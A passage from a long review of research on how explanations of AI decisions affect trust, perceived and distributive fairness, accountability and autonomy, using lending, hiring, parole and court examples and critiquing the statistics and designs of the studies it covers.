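People can also start using a system more without trusting it more. Kizilcec cites an experiment by Cramer and colleagues in which explaining why a system made its recommendations led people to accept more of them but did not increase their trust in it. If the lender wants officers to use a model it knows to be good, it should count how many still consult it after three months, with and without explanations, and treat the questionnaire answers as clues to why.

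## Measuring fairness

Perceived fairness is how fair people say a decision or system is, and researchers measure it with questionnaires. Distributive fairness is how evenly outcomes or errors fall across groups, and researchers measure it by counting decisions. One can rise while the other falls. An explanation that reveals discrimination should lower perceived fairness, and a tactful refusal letter can raise it without changing who is refused.

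### What people rate as fair

Psychologists who study how people judge human decisions distinguish several kinds of justice. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, describe four. For the refused loan applicant, they would be:

- **Outcome** (distributive justice): whether she deserved the refusal, given her circumstances and how other applicants fared.
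- **Procedure** (procedural justice): whether the lender considered the right facts in the right way.
- **Information** (informational justice): whether the lender explained the refusal candidly, thoroughly and in a way that suited her.
- **Treatment** (interactional justice): whether the lender treated her with dignity and respect.

Questionnaires measure distributive justice as one person's opinion about an outcome. Measuring distributive fairness requires counting outcomes across groups, so it can't be done from a single case.

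The argument for explaining decisions is that a thorough explanation helps people judge the procedure, and that people who consider the procedure fair are more likely to consider the outcome fair.

Binns and colleagues tested whether the kind of explanation affects such opinions. They invented cases in which a computer turned someone down for a loan, a promotion or cheap car insurance, or froze a bank account. The explanation was a feature attribution, a counterfactual explanation, the most similar past case, or statistics about people of the same age, sex or income. Participants rated statements such as "The decision-making process was fair" from 1 to 5.

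In one online experiment, 325 people judged 12 cases each, with the same kind of explanation every time or with none. The cases affected the fairness ratings so much that they obscured any effect of the explanations. In another experiment, 65 people saw the same person turned down by four lenders or insurers, each with a different kind of explanation, and the kind of explanation did affect the ratings.

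The larger experiment had 65 people in each group, enough to reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more between two groups, so it may have missed smaller effects. But it is closer to real life, because an applicant normally gets one explanation from one lender. If a lender asks people to compare four letters side by side, they will probably prefer one. Sending that letter may still not change how fair applicants think the lender is.

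Questions about fairness are also harder to answer than they look. In early tests, people answered them as if they had been asked whether they agreed with the decision, so Binns and colleagues added a separate question about agreement. They left out questions about how people were treated, because participants found these hard to apply to a computer. But some of the 19 people who discussed the cases in person brought up treatment themselves, and one complained that the system was "reducing a human being to a percentage".

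The explanation that gets the highest fairness ratings may not be the best at revealing unfairness. *Explaining Models* (Dodge, Liao and colleagues, 2019) studied the same four kinds of explanation. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the study as finding that explanations of single cases, such as similar examples, helped people notice that the model treated some cases less fairly than others. Explanations of how the model used its features made people more confident that they understood it and led them to rate it as fairer. A company that wants good ratings therefore has a reason to choose an explanation that reveals little. *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment by John-Mathews that demonstrates this incentive.

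The amount of information can also affect perceived fairness, according to *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2024), which cites an experiment that Schoeffer and others published in 2022. Deck and colleagues report some evidence that explanations improve opinions about information, but mostly inconclusive results for procedure and outcome. A plausible reason, which they take from Lee and others, is that an explanation helps people understand the decision but may also show them something about the model that they consider wrong.

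A single question about overall fairness would hide such opposing effects, so a questionnaire should ask about each kind of justice separately. Things other than explanations may also make a decision seem fairer. Yurrita, Draws and colleagues examined explanations, human oversight and the chance to contest a decision in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023).

### The effect of getting what you want

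People rate a system as fairer when it decides in their favour. Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, ran an experiment on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's site for small online jobs. They told workers that a new algorithm would decide who earned a "Masters" qualification, which gives access to tasks that often pay more. Each worker saw that the algorithm's error rates were either very similar across demographic groups or much higher for some groups. Each then received a randomly chosen pass or fail and rated the algorithm's fairness.

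Workers gave higher ratings when the algorithm passed them and when it had no group bias. Passing had the larger effect, although it gave workers no information about how the algorithm treated anyone else.

A lender could therefore discriminate openly and still do well in a survey of its applicants. Suppose that approved applicants give an average rating of 4 out of 5, refused applicants give 2.5, and one applicant in ten belongs to a minority:

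| Lender | Approves | Average fairness rating |
|---|---|---|
| Treats both groups alike | 60% of each group | 3.40 |
| Discriminates | Everyone in the majority, nobody in the minority | 3.85 |

In this invented example, the lender that refuses the whole minority gets the better rating because it approves more people. To avoid this, the survey should compare only people who got the same outcome, and report each group's answers separately. It may still find that explanations have little effect among refused applicants. Deck and colleagues describe a study by Shulner-Tal and others in which people tended to see negative decisions as unfair whatever explanation they received.

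### Choosing what to count

Distributive fairness has several definitions, and a model can satisfy one while failing another. Demographic parity means that each group has the same approval rate. Equal opportunity means that people who would repay have the same chance of approval in every group.

Suppose a lender has 100 applicants from each of two groups, and 80 people in group A would repay but only 50 in group B. A perfect model approves only the people who would repay, and all of them. It satisfies equal opportunity because it approves every good borrower, but it does not satisfy demographic parity because it approves 80% of group A and 50% of group B. Group B's approval rate is 62.5% of group A's, below the 80% threshold that US hiring guidelines use for evidence of adverse impact.

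If the lender instead approves 65 people from each group, it achieves demographic parity, but it has to refuse at least 15 people in group A who would repay and approve at least 15 in group B who would default. No explanation can show which definition of fairness is right, so researchers should specify one in the plan they register.

### The same advice with different words highlighted

Schoeffer and colleagues tested whether highlighting words in a text leads to more even decisions about men and women. They asked 600 online participants to judge whether short biographies belonged to professors or teachers, and paid a bonus of £0.05 for each correct answer. Recruiters make similar judgements when they search for candidates online.

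The experiment kept the advice constant while varying the explanation:

1. The researchers trained two models. One could use only words related to the jobs, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten". The other could use only words that predict gender, such as pronouns, "husband" or "dance".
2. They chose 14 biographies for which both models gave the same answer with similar probabilities.
3. The models were right about eight of these people and wrong about six. All six mistakes matched gender stereotypes, with three women professors labelled as teachers and three men teachers labelled as professors.
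4. One group of participants saw only the models' answers. A second group also saw the job-related words highlighted, and a third saw the gendered words highlighted.

| | No highlighting | Job-related words | Gendered words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 59.5% | 56.9% | 58.0% |
| Professors wrongly called teachers: gap between women and men | 19.3 points | Larger | 9.7 points |
| Teachers wrongly called professors: gap between men and women | 19.0 points | Larger | Smaller |
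| Fairness rating of the model, out of 5 | Not asked | 3.53 | 2.54 |

The differences in accuracy were not significant. Highlighting gendered words halved one of the gaps but did not make people better at spotting the model's mistakes. They overrode the advice more often when the model classified a woman as a teacher, whether or not she was one.

An invented example shows how this narrows the gap without improving accuracy. Suppose the model labels 100 women as teachers, but 50 of them are professors. Without highlighting, people override the label for 25 of the professors and 15 of the teachers. Highlighting gendered words leads them to override it for five more women in each group. Five more professors get the right label and five more teachers get the wrong one, so the number of mistakes stays the same. Fewer women professors miss out on suitable job advertisements, which may be worthwhile,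 but the same effect would not help a lender that wants its officers to reduce the number of mistakes.

Job-related words made the stereotyped advice look reasonable, so people were less likely to correct the model when it called a male teacher a professor. People who saw these words also wrongly called more women teachers professors, so the pattern was not entirely stereotyped, but the increase was larger for men, which widened the gap. Some of the changes with gendered words were not statistically significant, such as the rise in correct overrides for women (p = .083).

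The participants affected the gap in error rates between women and men much more than the highlighting did. Anyone who followed all the advice would have mislabelled three of the four women professors and none of the three men, a gap of 75 percentage points. Among people who saw no highlighting, the gap was 19 points.

The fairness ratings did not reflect how the models treated the people in the biographies. Participants rated the model that used gendered words one point lower, even though both models made exactly the same mistakes. Part of this difference was almost guaranteed, because one of the three statements participants rated was that it was fair to consider the highlighted words.

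People who gave the lowest fairness ratings overrode 52% of the advice, compared with 31% for those who gave the highest. But the balance of helpful and harmful overrides was about the same in both groups, so low ratings did not show that people knew which advice to override.

### Seeing the bias and following it anyway

Gendered words made people resist stereotyped advice about jobs, but Goyal and colleagues found that explanations had the opposite effect on decisions about loans. They gave 350 online participants records from the lending site Prosper and asked them to predict whether each borrower would repay on time. Predicting repayment counted as approving the loan.

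The researchers added an invented gender or university to each record and trained models that were biased against women. Some participants worked with a model that used gender directly. Others worked with one that used the university, where attending a women's college served as a proxy for being a woman. In each set of ten applicants, the model approved three of the five men and two of the five women. Some participants also saw a feature attribution, which had these effects:

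| Change when people saw the attribution | Model used gender | Model used university |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness rating, out of 5 | −0.89 | +0.11 (not significant) |
| Women approved | −13 points | −7 points |
| Men approved | −4 points (not significant) | 0 points |
| Women's approval rate divided by men's | −0.13 | −0.10 |

When the attribution listed gender, people recognised that the model was unfair, but they still approved fewer women than people who saw no attribution did. When it listed the university, they did not recognise the bias and again approved fewer women. Some used the attribution as a reason to agree with the model, justifying their decisions about graduates of women's colleges by saying that the college was not a good one.

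The two experiments may have had different results because one showed participants more information besides gender, though neither tested this possibility. In the biographies, every highlighted word came from a vocabulary chosen to predict gender, so there was little else to justify the advice. In the loan records, gender was one bar on a chart that also showed the size of the loan and the applicant's job. A participant could dislike the use of gender and still find other reasons to refuse the loan.

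Measured accuracy rose by about 4 points when the model used gender and 2 when it used the university. This does not show that the extra refusals were justified, because the researchers had assigned the invented genders so that 60% of men and 40% of women repaid on time, and they calculated accuracy from the same pattern. Decisions that agreed with the biased model therefore tended to be scored as correct. A lender that scores its officers against biased records would have the same problem.

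After the first ten loans, the researchers told everyone that the model's approval rate for women was less than 80% of its rate for men. They also told some participants which universities were women's colleges. Among people who had seen attributions based on the university, approvals of women then rose by 7 points for those told only about the approval rates and by 10 points for those told both facts. However, no group judged the second set without a warning, so practice may explain part of the rise.

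The warnings mostly undid the harm the attributions had caused. But people who had both an attribution and a warning did not approve women and men at significantly more equal rates than people who had neither. One participant who had been warned still wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

Such effects may persist. Goyal and colleagues cite a rental housing experiment by Wang, Liang and Yin (2023), in which explanations of a biased model led people to make less fair decisions even after they stopped seeing the model's advice.

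### A gap that shrinks by chance

A newer paper, *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026), reports that explanations can make decisions fairer if they describe the model's bias directly. In its experiment, 48 people decided whether to grant parole to candidates with criminal histories taken from real records. The researchers varied each candidate's race and sex independently of the criminal history. A decision counted as correct if it denied parole to someone who later reoffended or granted it to someone who did not.

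Each participant made 8 decisions alone, 16 with an AI's recommendations, and 32 with recommendations and a chart of the AI's ethnic bias. For each person, the researchers calculated the gap in accuracy between decisions about Black candidates and decisions about white candidates. The average gap was 26.6 points without the AI, 16.7 with recommendations alone, and 11.1 with both recommendations and a chart.

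The unequal numbers of decisions alone could produce this decline. With 8 decisions, each person judged four Black and four white candidates, so one extra mistake about either group moved the gap by 25 points, compared with about 6 points with 32 decisions. The researchers also ignored the direction of each person's gap, so people who happened to do better on Black candidates could not offset those who did better on white ones.

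The following calculation, which does not come from the paper, shows how large the average gap would be if nobody were biased:

1. Suppose everyone is right 60% of the time about both groups, which is close to the reported accuracy in all three conditions.
2. With *n* candidates per group, the difference between a person's two accuracy rates has a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / *n*). For *n* = 16, this is 17.3 points.
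3. Ignoring its direction, a normally distributed difference averages about 0.8 times its standard deviation. For *n* = 16, this gives about 14 points.
4. The normal distribution is only an approximation when *n* is small. Listing every possible pair of scores and weighting each by its probability gives the exact figures in the table.

| Decisions per person | Candidates per group | Gap from chance alone | Reported gap by race | Reported gap by sex |
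|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 26.7 | 26.6 | 24.5 |
| 16 | 8 | 19.2 | 16.7 | 17.2 |
| 32 | 16 | 13.7 | 11.1 | 11.0 |

None of the reported gaps is larger than unbiased people would produce by chance. Most are slightly smaller, which could happen if some candidates were easier to judge than others. Chance would also explain why the gap between men and women fell as much, even though the charts showed only ethnic bias.

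The charts could hardly have helped people recognise bad advice, because they were randomly generated. The recommendations were not informative either, since the researchers balanced them to be right half the time. Daish and colleagues acknowledge that neither was informative and write that it is unclear why decisions became fairer.

They did consider the unequal numbers of decisions. Before the experiment, they ran a simulation with synthetic data, and they report that the variability introduced by the design was not significant. This is hard to reconcile with the calculation above. The simulation may have looked at average accuracy instead of the size of the gaps, and average accuracy does not depend on how many decisions people make.

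The paper also reports that the share of parole denials that were right rose from 45% when people worked alone to 63% with the charts. Small numbers may have distorted this result too. Half of the candidates had reoffended, and people working alone were right about 60% of all candidates, so more than half of their denials, taken together, must have been right. The 45% is an average of each person's own percentage, and with only eight decisions each, some people may have denied parole just once or twice, or never.

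The researchers could check the main result with the data they already have. They could draw eight decisions per person from each condition, with the same mix of candidates every time, and recalculate the gaps. If the charts made people fairer, the gaps should still be smaller with the charts than without them.

Schoeffer and colleagues largely avoided the problem by showing everyone the same 14 biographies and comparing error rates across whole groups of participants. But with this method, opposite biases within a group cancel out. A study can report both measures if every condition has the same number of decisions.

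### Seven common claims

Deck and colleagues reviewed 175 articles that linked explanations to fairness and sorted their claims into seven types. The table gives one of their main objections to each.

| Claim about explanations | Objection |
|---|---|
| They make systems fair, in some unspecified sense | Definitions of fairness conflict, and people can understand a model fully and still find it unfair |
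| They let people report whether a model is fair | A model that ignores gender can still treat men and women unequally |
| They show where unfairness comes from | The answer depends on which definition of fairness the analyst assumes |
| They help people remove unfairness | Making a model ignore gender or race can leave a disadvantaged group worse off |
| They help people judge whether a system is fair | A misleading explanation can hide unfair treatment |
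| They make people see a system as fairer | People may then fail to recognise that it treats them unfairly |
| They let people apply their own sense of fairness to decisions | People may follow or override the advice in the wrong cases |

Several of these objections concern the idea that a model is fair if it does not use sensitive facts such as race or gender. A model can discriminate without using them, as the model in the loan experiment did against women by using their universities. Removing the sensitive fact can also do harm when the same evidence means different things for different groups. Deck and colleagues give the example of standardised tests for college. Some students can afford coaching and several attempts, so the same score may predict different results for people from different backgrounds. A model that uses the applicant's group can allow for this, but its feature attribution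 will show that it used a sensitive fact. Someone who judges fairness from the attribution alone may reject the fairer model.

An auditor can often test distributive fairness without any explanation, by counting refusals and errors in each group. Explanations may be more useful afterwards. If a lender finds that it refuses too many women who would have repaid, a feature attribution might suggest that the applicant's university is the feature causing these refusals. The lender could then retrain the model without that feature and count again.

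Explanations can also treat groups unequally. Deck and colleagues cite studies in which explanations were less faithful for some groups than for others, and work on how much people must change to reverse a refusal. Suppose a lender refuses 40% of men and 40% of women but, according to its counterfactual explanations, the refused men needed £2,000 more income on average to be approved and the refused women needed £6,000 more. The lender can measure this inequality by comparing the average change in its explanations for each group, provided it also checks that applicants who make the change do get approved.

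## Measuring accountability

People are accountable for a decision if they have to justify it to someone who can judge the justification and impose consequences. The lender that refused the loan applicant, for example, might have to defend the refusal to an ombudsman, who can order the lender to reconsider and pay compensation. An explanation makes the lender accountable only if the applicant and the ombudsman can use it to judge the refusal.

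Researchers can measure whom people blame for a bad decision, whether decision subjects manage to get it changed, and whether an overseer such as the ombudsman can tell a good justification from a bad one. Blame is the easiest to measure because it takes only a questionnaire, but it is also the weakest measure of accountability, because people can blame a developer who will never have to answer to anyone.

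### Whom people blame

Explanations are supposed to help people trace a harmful decision to whoever was responsible for it. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022), in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, argue that they may do the opposite when a system produces them after the decision:

1. According to the philosopher Scanlon, blaming someone is a response to the reasons they acted on.
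2. A system that gives reasons for its decisions therefore looks like something people can blame. It may also seem more capable, and more as if it acts on purpose, than a system that gives none.
3. If people direct their blame at the system, they may overlook the company that built it.
4. Explanations may also make decision subjects seem responsible. If the lender tells the applicant that an income of £45,000 would have been enough, the refusal can look like her own doing, though she had no say in the rule and may be unable to earn more.
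5. Developers control what the explanations contain, so they could use the system or the applicant as a scapegoat.

A year later, three of the four researchers tested part of this argument in *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023), running three online experiments with 1,153 people in total. In the first, 209 people read about a company whose AI had rejected Taylor, an applicant for a programming job. The AI gave no reason, cited her lack of experience, or said it had rejected her because she was a woman. Participants rated how much blame the AI, its developer and the company deserved, from 0 to 6.

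The other two experiments were set in an imaginary hospital, where an AI decided that Taylor's symptoms were not urgent. She waited eight hours, then either received medication or died. No real company would admit to rejecting someone for being a woman, so the third experiment also included a discriminatory reason that a hospital might lawfully give, the patient's race in a case of kidney disease.

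Across the three experiments, an explanation by itself did not detectably change how much people blamed anyone. A discriminatory explanation increased blame most for the developers, less for the company or hospital, and hardly at all for the AI. Taylor's death mainly increased blame on the hospital.

These results, and the comments in which participants justified their ratings, count against the idea that explanations shift blame onto the system. People who wrote that the AI was to blame, or stressed its part in the decision, blamed it about as much as they blamed the humans. They also blamed the developer about 0.3 points more than other participants did, after the researchers controlled for the other views people expressed, so people evidently do not have a fixed amount of blame to divide up.

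Participants also expected more of the humans than of the AI. In the hospital experiments, they rated the AI's duty to make sure the decision was right at about 3.3 out of 6, compared with 4.4 for the developer and 4.8 for the hospital.

The experiments could have missed a small shift. With roughly 380 people for each kind of explanation, even the pooled analysis could reliably detect only differences of about 0.2 standard deviations or more. Lima and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which people blamed a machine's users less when the machine explained its mistake. Nobody rated how much blame Taylor herself deserved, so the claim that explanations turn decision subjects into scapegoats remains untested. That rating would be easy to add, and if the claim is right, people should blame the loan applicant more after reading that £45,000 would have been enough than after reading only that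 the lender refused her.

The results do suggest a different danger: a company with a discriminatory model can avoid extra blame by giving a bland reason. Developers whose system cited a lack of experience received about as much blame as those whose system gave no reason, and only an admission of discrimination increased the blame.

### Whether decision-makers feel responsible

A loan officer who thinks of a refusal as the model's decision may check it less carefully. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, in *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), propose that explanations encourage this attitude. They asked 200 people to judge whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000. An AI advised them, and the researchers altered some of its inputs so that it was wrong half the time. About half of the participants also saw feature attributions produced with SHAP. The participants never learned which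 answers were right. Afterwards, they rated how clear and competent the AI was and how responsible it was for the outcome.

People who found the AI clearer also gave it more responsibility (correlation 0.63), and those who gave it more responsibility more often abandoned a right answer for the AI's wrong one (correlation 0.32). Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations make an AI seem more transparent, which leads people to give it more responsibility and then follow its mistakes.

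The experiment gives only weak support for that chain of effects. The researchers randomly assigned the explanations, but the later links are only correlations. These could arise because someone who is impressed by an AI may call it clear, competent and responsible. The correlation between seeing an explanation and giving the AI responsibility was 0.10. With 200 people, chance would produce a correlation at least that far from zero about one time in six.

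Another difficulty is that one statement in the questionnaire combined responsibility with contribution, calling the outcome "the responsibility (contribution) of the AI". A participant could agree because the AI had contributed to the answer, while still accepting that she herself would be held accountable for it.

A better experiment would vary responsibility directly by telling half of the participants that they will have to defend their decisions in an interview, and showing explanations to half of each group. Matschak and colleagues cite research in which people thought more carefully when they expected to justify themselves. If explanations do harm by weakening people's sense of responsibility, they should lead people to follow more wrong advice when there is no interview, and expecting an interview should remove most of that effect. If explanations do harm only by making the AI seem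 competent, the interview should reduce mistakes about equally with and without explanations.

### When fewer people appeal

An explanation can show someone that they have grounds to appeal a decision about them, or persuade them not to appeal. *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a November 2026 press release from ResponseSource, describes an experiment by researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin. They asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with help from an AI. One group got no explanation, another was told how the AI worked, and a third was told how the AI had reached its recommendation.

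Participants answered on seven-point scales. Their confidence that the process was reliable averaged 2.82 without an explanation and 4.22 with one. Their emotional trust in the process rose from 2.72 to 3.60. Their intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 if they learned how the AI worked, and to 4.33 if they learned how it reached its recommendation.

The researchers attribute the rise in trust mainly to a feeling of respect, which accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022) is also consistent with the idea that explanations make automated rulings more acceptable. It found that rulings that were easier to interpret narrowed the gap in perceived fairness between AI and human judges. But a courteous letter could make the losing party feel respected without helping them find a mistake.

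The reported results do not separate right rulings from wrong ones, so they cannot show whether the drop in appeals would be good for the people involved. Someone who decides not to appeal a correct ruling saves money and months of worry, and the court can spend the time on other cases, but someone who decides not to appeal a wrong ruling loses the chance to have it corrected.

An invented example shows how different the effects could be. Suppose a court rules against 1,000 people, 200 of them wrongly, and that every justified appeal succeeds and every other appeal fails. Without explanations, half of the people appeal, whether or not the ruling was right. One kind of explanation helps people see whether they have a case, while another merely reassures them:

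| | No explanation | Informative explanation | Reassuring explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals against right rulings | 400 | 240 | 296 |
| Appeals against wrong rulings | 100 | 130 | 74 |
| All appeals | 500 | 370 | 370 |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 20% | 35% | 20% |
| Wrong rulings that nobody appeals | 100 | 70 | 126 |

Both explanations reduce the number of appeals by 130, but the informative one leads to 30 more corrections and the reassuring one to 26 fewer. A court that counted only appeals could not tell them apart. The success rate of appeals would not reveal the harm done by the reassuring explanation either, because that rate stays at 20%. Finding that harm requires checking the rulings that nobody appealed for mistakes.

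People may also act differently from how they say they would. An appeal takes money, time and often a lawyer, and someone who has lost her home or job may react differently from someone who is imagining it. The experiment is good evidence that explanations can make people less inclined to object. It is still unknown whether they then give up good cases, weak ones or both.

### Whether an overseer can spot a bad justification

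An ombudsman who asks the lender to justify a refusal needs a way to reject a bad answer. Zhou and Joachims (2023) argue in *How to Explain and Justify Almost Any Decision* that checking whether the answer is true is not enough. They built a program to defend any decision with verifiable facts, and tested how often it could defend a deliberately racist system.

They used records from Florida of 6,172 defendants, whose risk of reoffending had been scored by the commercial tool COMPAS. The program worked as follows:

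1. It treated 4,937 of the records as public information about past defendants. The other 1,235 people were the ones whose classification as high or low risk it had to defend.
2. It took every combination of up to two facts, such as the current charge and the number of earlier convictions. It never used race, sex or age.
3. For each combination, it checked whether past defendants who shared those facts had reoffended significantly more or less often than defendants in general.
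4. To defend a high-risk label, it looked for a combination that fitted the defendant and went with more reoffending. To defend a low-risk label, it looked for one that went with less.

For example, a defendant might have several earlier convictions but face only a minor charge. If the records link earlier convictions to high risk and minor charges to low risk, the program can use the convictions to justify a high-risk label or the charge to justify a low-risk one. Because the program tries so many combinations, it will also find some patterns that are due to chance.

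The program could defend either label for 846 of the 1,235 defendants (68.5%) and only one label for the other 389. Zhou and Joachims then applied the program to four systems. The last column of the table, calculated from their counts, covers only those 389 defendants.

| How the system chose the label | Decisions it could defend | Decisions it could defend where only one label was defensible |
|---|---|---|
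| COMPAS scores | 91.5% | 73% |
| The defendant's race | 88.2% | 62% |
| Perfect knowledge of who reoffended | 91.7% | 74% |
| At random | 83.2% | 47% |

The racist system could give a true and relevant justification for almost as many of its decisions as a system that was never wrong. An overseer who examined one case at a time would therefore usually see such a justification from either system. Allowing three facts instead of two hardly changed the results.

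An overseer could do better by also asking for the best argument for the opposite decision. If both arguments withstand scrutiny, the lender's justification is little help in judging whether it decided correctly. The systems differ more in the remaining cases (last column). Even in those cases, a low percentage would not prove discrimination, since the random system has the lowest.

Comparing many cases can also expose contradictions, such as a system citing a minor charge in one case and disregarding it in the next. But honest explanations also contradict one another, because they leave things out to stay short. Zhou and Joachims found no obvious level of contradiction that separates a dishonest system from an honest one. They recommend that auditors test their own justifications on public data and use measures that cover all of a system's decisions. In this case, counting the labels by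 race would expose the racist system immediately.

This study had no human participants. It assumes that people would accept any justification that is short, matches the case and agrees with past records, but some would surely ask what else the system had considered. An experiment could give ombudsmen files from a racist system and a fairer one, and ask them which decisions to investigate. Some would see only the lender's justification, some would also see the best opposing argument, and some would see the totals by race. The experiment would measure how much more often each group chooses to investigate the racist system's decisions than the fairer system's, because an ombudsman who investigates every decision has not distinguished between the two systems.

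### What the law promises

European law gives some people a right to an explanation. Under Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), someone subject to a significant decision made solely by automated means can ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled in case C-203/22 on what this requires. The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check.

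The court held that the company must explain, in a form the person can understand, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. Giving her a complex formula is not enough, but the company may meet the requirement by telling her how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must show the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see.

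Article 86 of the EU AI Act also covers decisions that a person makes using the output of a high-risk system, a category that includes most systems for assessing creditworthiness. It gives people significantly harmed by such a decision the right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Under the Act as passed in 2024, this right applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules on high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as lending. The proposal would postpone the rules that define which systems are high-risk but not Article 86, so the right could take effect before the definition it depends on.

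A letter can satisfy a legal duty and still be of little use in a dispute. Suppose the lender recorded the applicant's income as £13,000 instead of £30,000. If it tells her only that she would have needed £45,000, she will not discover the error. She needs to see the figure it used. If she objects to the lender counting postcodes at all, she needs to know why it does. Kolářová and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, argue that people cannot judge whether a system is legitimate unless they know the norms behind it as well as how it works.

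### Do explanations help people win?

None of the experiments above measured whether explanations help people overturn wrong decisions. Even more basic evidence is scarce in the courts. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of research on the UK, found no study of what happened to individuals after an AI-assisted process sorted, advised on or decided their case. The evaluations it found mostly covered the experience of the systems' operators.

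The lender could run a suitable experiment on its own refusals. Everyone would receive at least the explanation that the law requires, so nobody would lose a right by taking part. The lender would randomly divide refused applicants into three groups:

- One would get the standard letter.
- Another would get the same information in a warmer letter that thanks them for applying and acknowledges their disappointment.
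- The third would get a letter that also lists the facts the lender used, marks the ones that mattered most, states the rule it applied and says how to challenge each of these.

Independent reviewers would then reassess every refusal, including uncontested ones, without knowing which letter the applicant had received. They could not tell who would have repaid, but they could find wrong data and misapplied rules. After three months, the lender would correct any remaining mistakes.

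The main result would be the share of wrongly refused applicants in each group who had got the decision reversed by then. The lender should also count how many rightly refused applicants complained, since those complaints take up both sides' time, and how many of them won anyway. If the warmer letter reduced complaints from both rightly and wrongly refused applicants, it would have pacified people without informing them. If the detailed letter worked as intended, more of the wrongly refused applicants would win, and they would more often identify the actual mistake in their complaints.

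Such an experiment would have to be large. Suppose 10% of wrongly refused applicants win with the standard letter and 15% with the detailed one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the lender would need about 680 wrongly refused people in each group. If one refusal in five is wrong, that means about 3,400 refused applicants per group, or 10,200 files to review across three groups. A big lender could do this within its ordinary quality checks, and the reviewers would find about 2,000 wrong refusals.

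## Measuring autonomy

A person decides autonomously if she decides for her own reasons and can act on them. A loan officer who refuses applicants only because the screen recommends it falls short of this, and so does an applicant who cannot influence a decision about her own life. In Langer and colleagues' count, autonomy was the only promised benefit that nobody had tested. Researchers have since measured it in three ways:

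- They ask people how free they felt. The questions usually come from self-determination theory, which holds that people are motivated when they feel autonomous, competent and connected to others.
- They take the system away and measure how well people decide without it. An officer who can no longer assess a loan herself has little choice but to accept the model's answer.
- For decision subjects, they look at whether the person can obtain a different outcome.

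### Explaining why a likely answer is wrong

Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, measured both felt autonomy and unaided skill. Their 628 online participants chose the best of seven exercises for invented people such as Natalie, who is 62, does little exercise and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. Most explanations of AI advice are one-sided, giving only the reasons for the recommended option. The researchers built a system that instead compares the recommendation with the answer a person would probably give:

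1. An exercise scientist ranked exercises for 12 invented people. From these rankings, a model learned how much weight an expert gives to intensity, goals and preferences.
2. Twenty online workers made 100 choices of their own, and a second model learned the weights that lay people use.
3. For each new case, the system finds the AI's choice and the most likely different choice by a lay person, then works out where the expert's weights favour one over the other.
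4. A language model, GPT-4, turns those differences into a short text.

According to the screen for Natalie, many people would choose resistance training, which might build more muscle, but the AI suggested pilates, which would do more for her flexibility.

Participants answered five questions alone, then 14 under one of five conditions, then five more alone. The AI was right on ten of the 14. One group had no AI, and a second got one-sided explanations. A third saw the AI's recommendation contrasted with the predicted human answer, and a fourth saw it contrasted with a randomly chosen exercise. The fifth group answered first, and the AI then explained why its choice was better than theirs.

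| Support | Wrong advice followed | Correct afterwards, without AI | Felt autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 32% | Higher |
| One-sided explanation | 58% | 39% | Lower |
| Contrast with predicted answer | 58% | 47% | Higher |
| Contrast with random answer | 54% | 41% | Higher |
| Contrast with the person's own answer | 59% | 43% | Lower |

The scores in the third column are adjusted for how well people did at the start. People who had seen the predicted contrast scored 8 points higher than people who had seen one-sided explanations, which is less than half a question on the five-question test. The standardised mean difference was 0.35 (0.11 to 0.60) compared with one-sided explanations and 0.65 (0.37 to 0.94) compared with no AI.

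While they had the AI, the two groups were about equally accurate, at 56% with the predicted contrast and 58% with one-sided explanations. The difference of −0.15 (interval −0.39 to 0.10) was not significant, but the experiment does not rule out a loss of accuracy about as large as the gain in skill. Both groups did far better than people without AI, who scored 31%, but worse than the AI itself.

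It is also unclear whether the benefit came from predicting the person's answer. The contrastive texts may have been easier to learn from because they were shorter than the one-sided ones and covered only the points on which the two exercises differed. The random contrast shared these features, and the predicted contrast did not clearly outperform it (0.26, p = .09).

Comparisons with the no-AI group need more caution. The researchers excluded more than a fifth of the 800 people they recruited. They removed people who scored below 20% or kept choosing the same exercise, but only from the groups with AI, which could make those groups look better. The comparison between kinds of explanation is fairer because they applied the same rules to each.

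A lender might gain less from this method. Buçinca and colleagues expect it to be most useful when there are many options, because a loan officer who can only approve or refuse already knows the alternative.

### Learning without a recommendation

People may also learn more if they never see the AI's answer. In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, Gajos and Mamykina (2022) asked people which of two meals contained more of a nutrient. Each nutrition fact, such as avocados being high in fat, came up in three questions, and the AI helped only with the second. Comparing the third answer with the first showed whether people had learned the fact.

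The researchers measured learning as a share of the possible improvement, so someone who went from 60% to 70% would score 0.25. In each of three experiments, they compared one form of AI help with no AI, where people were told only whether their answer was right.

| AI help | People | Learning with AI help | Learning without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
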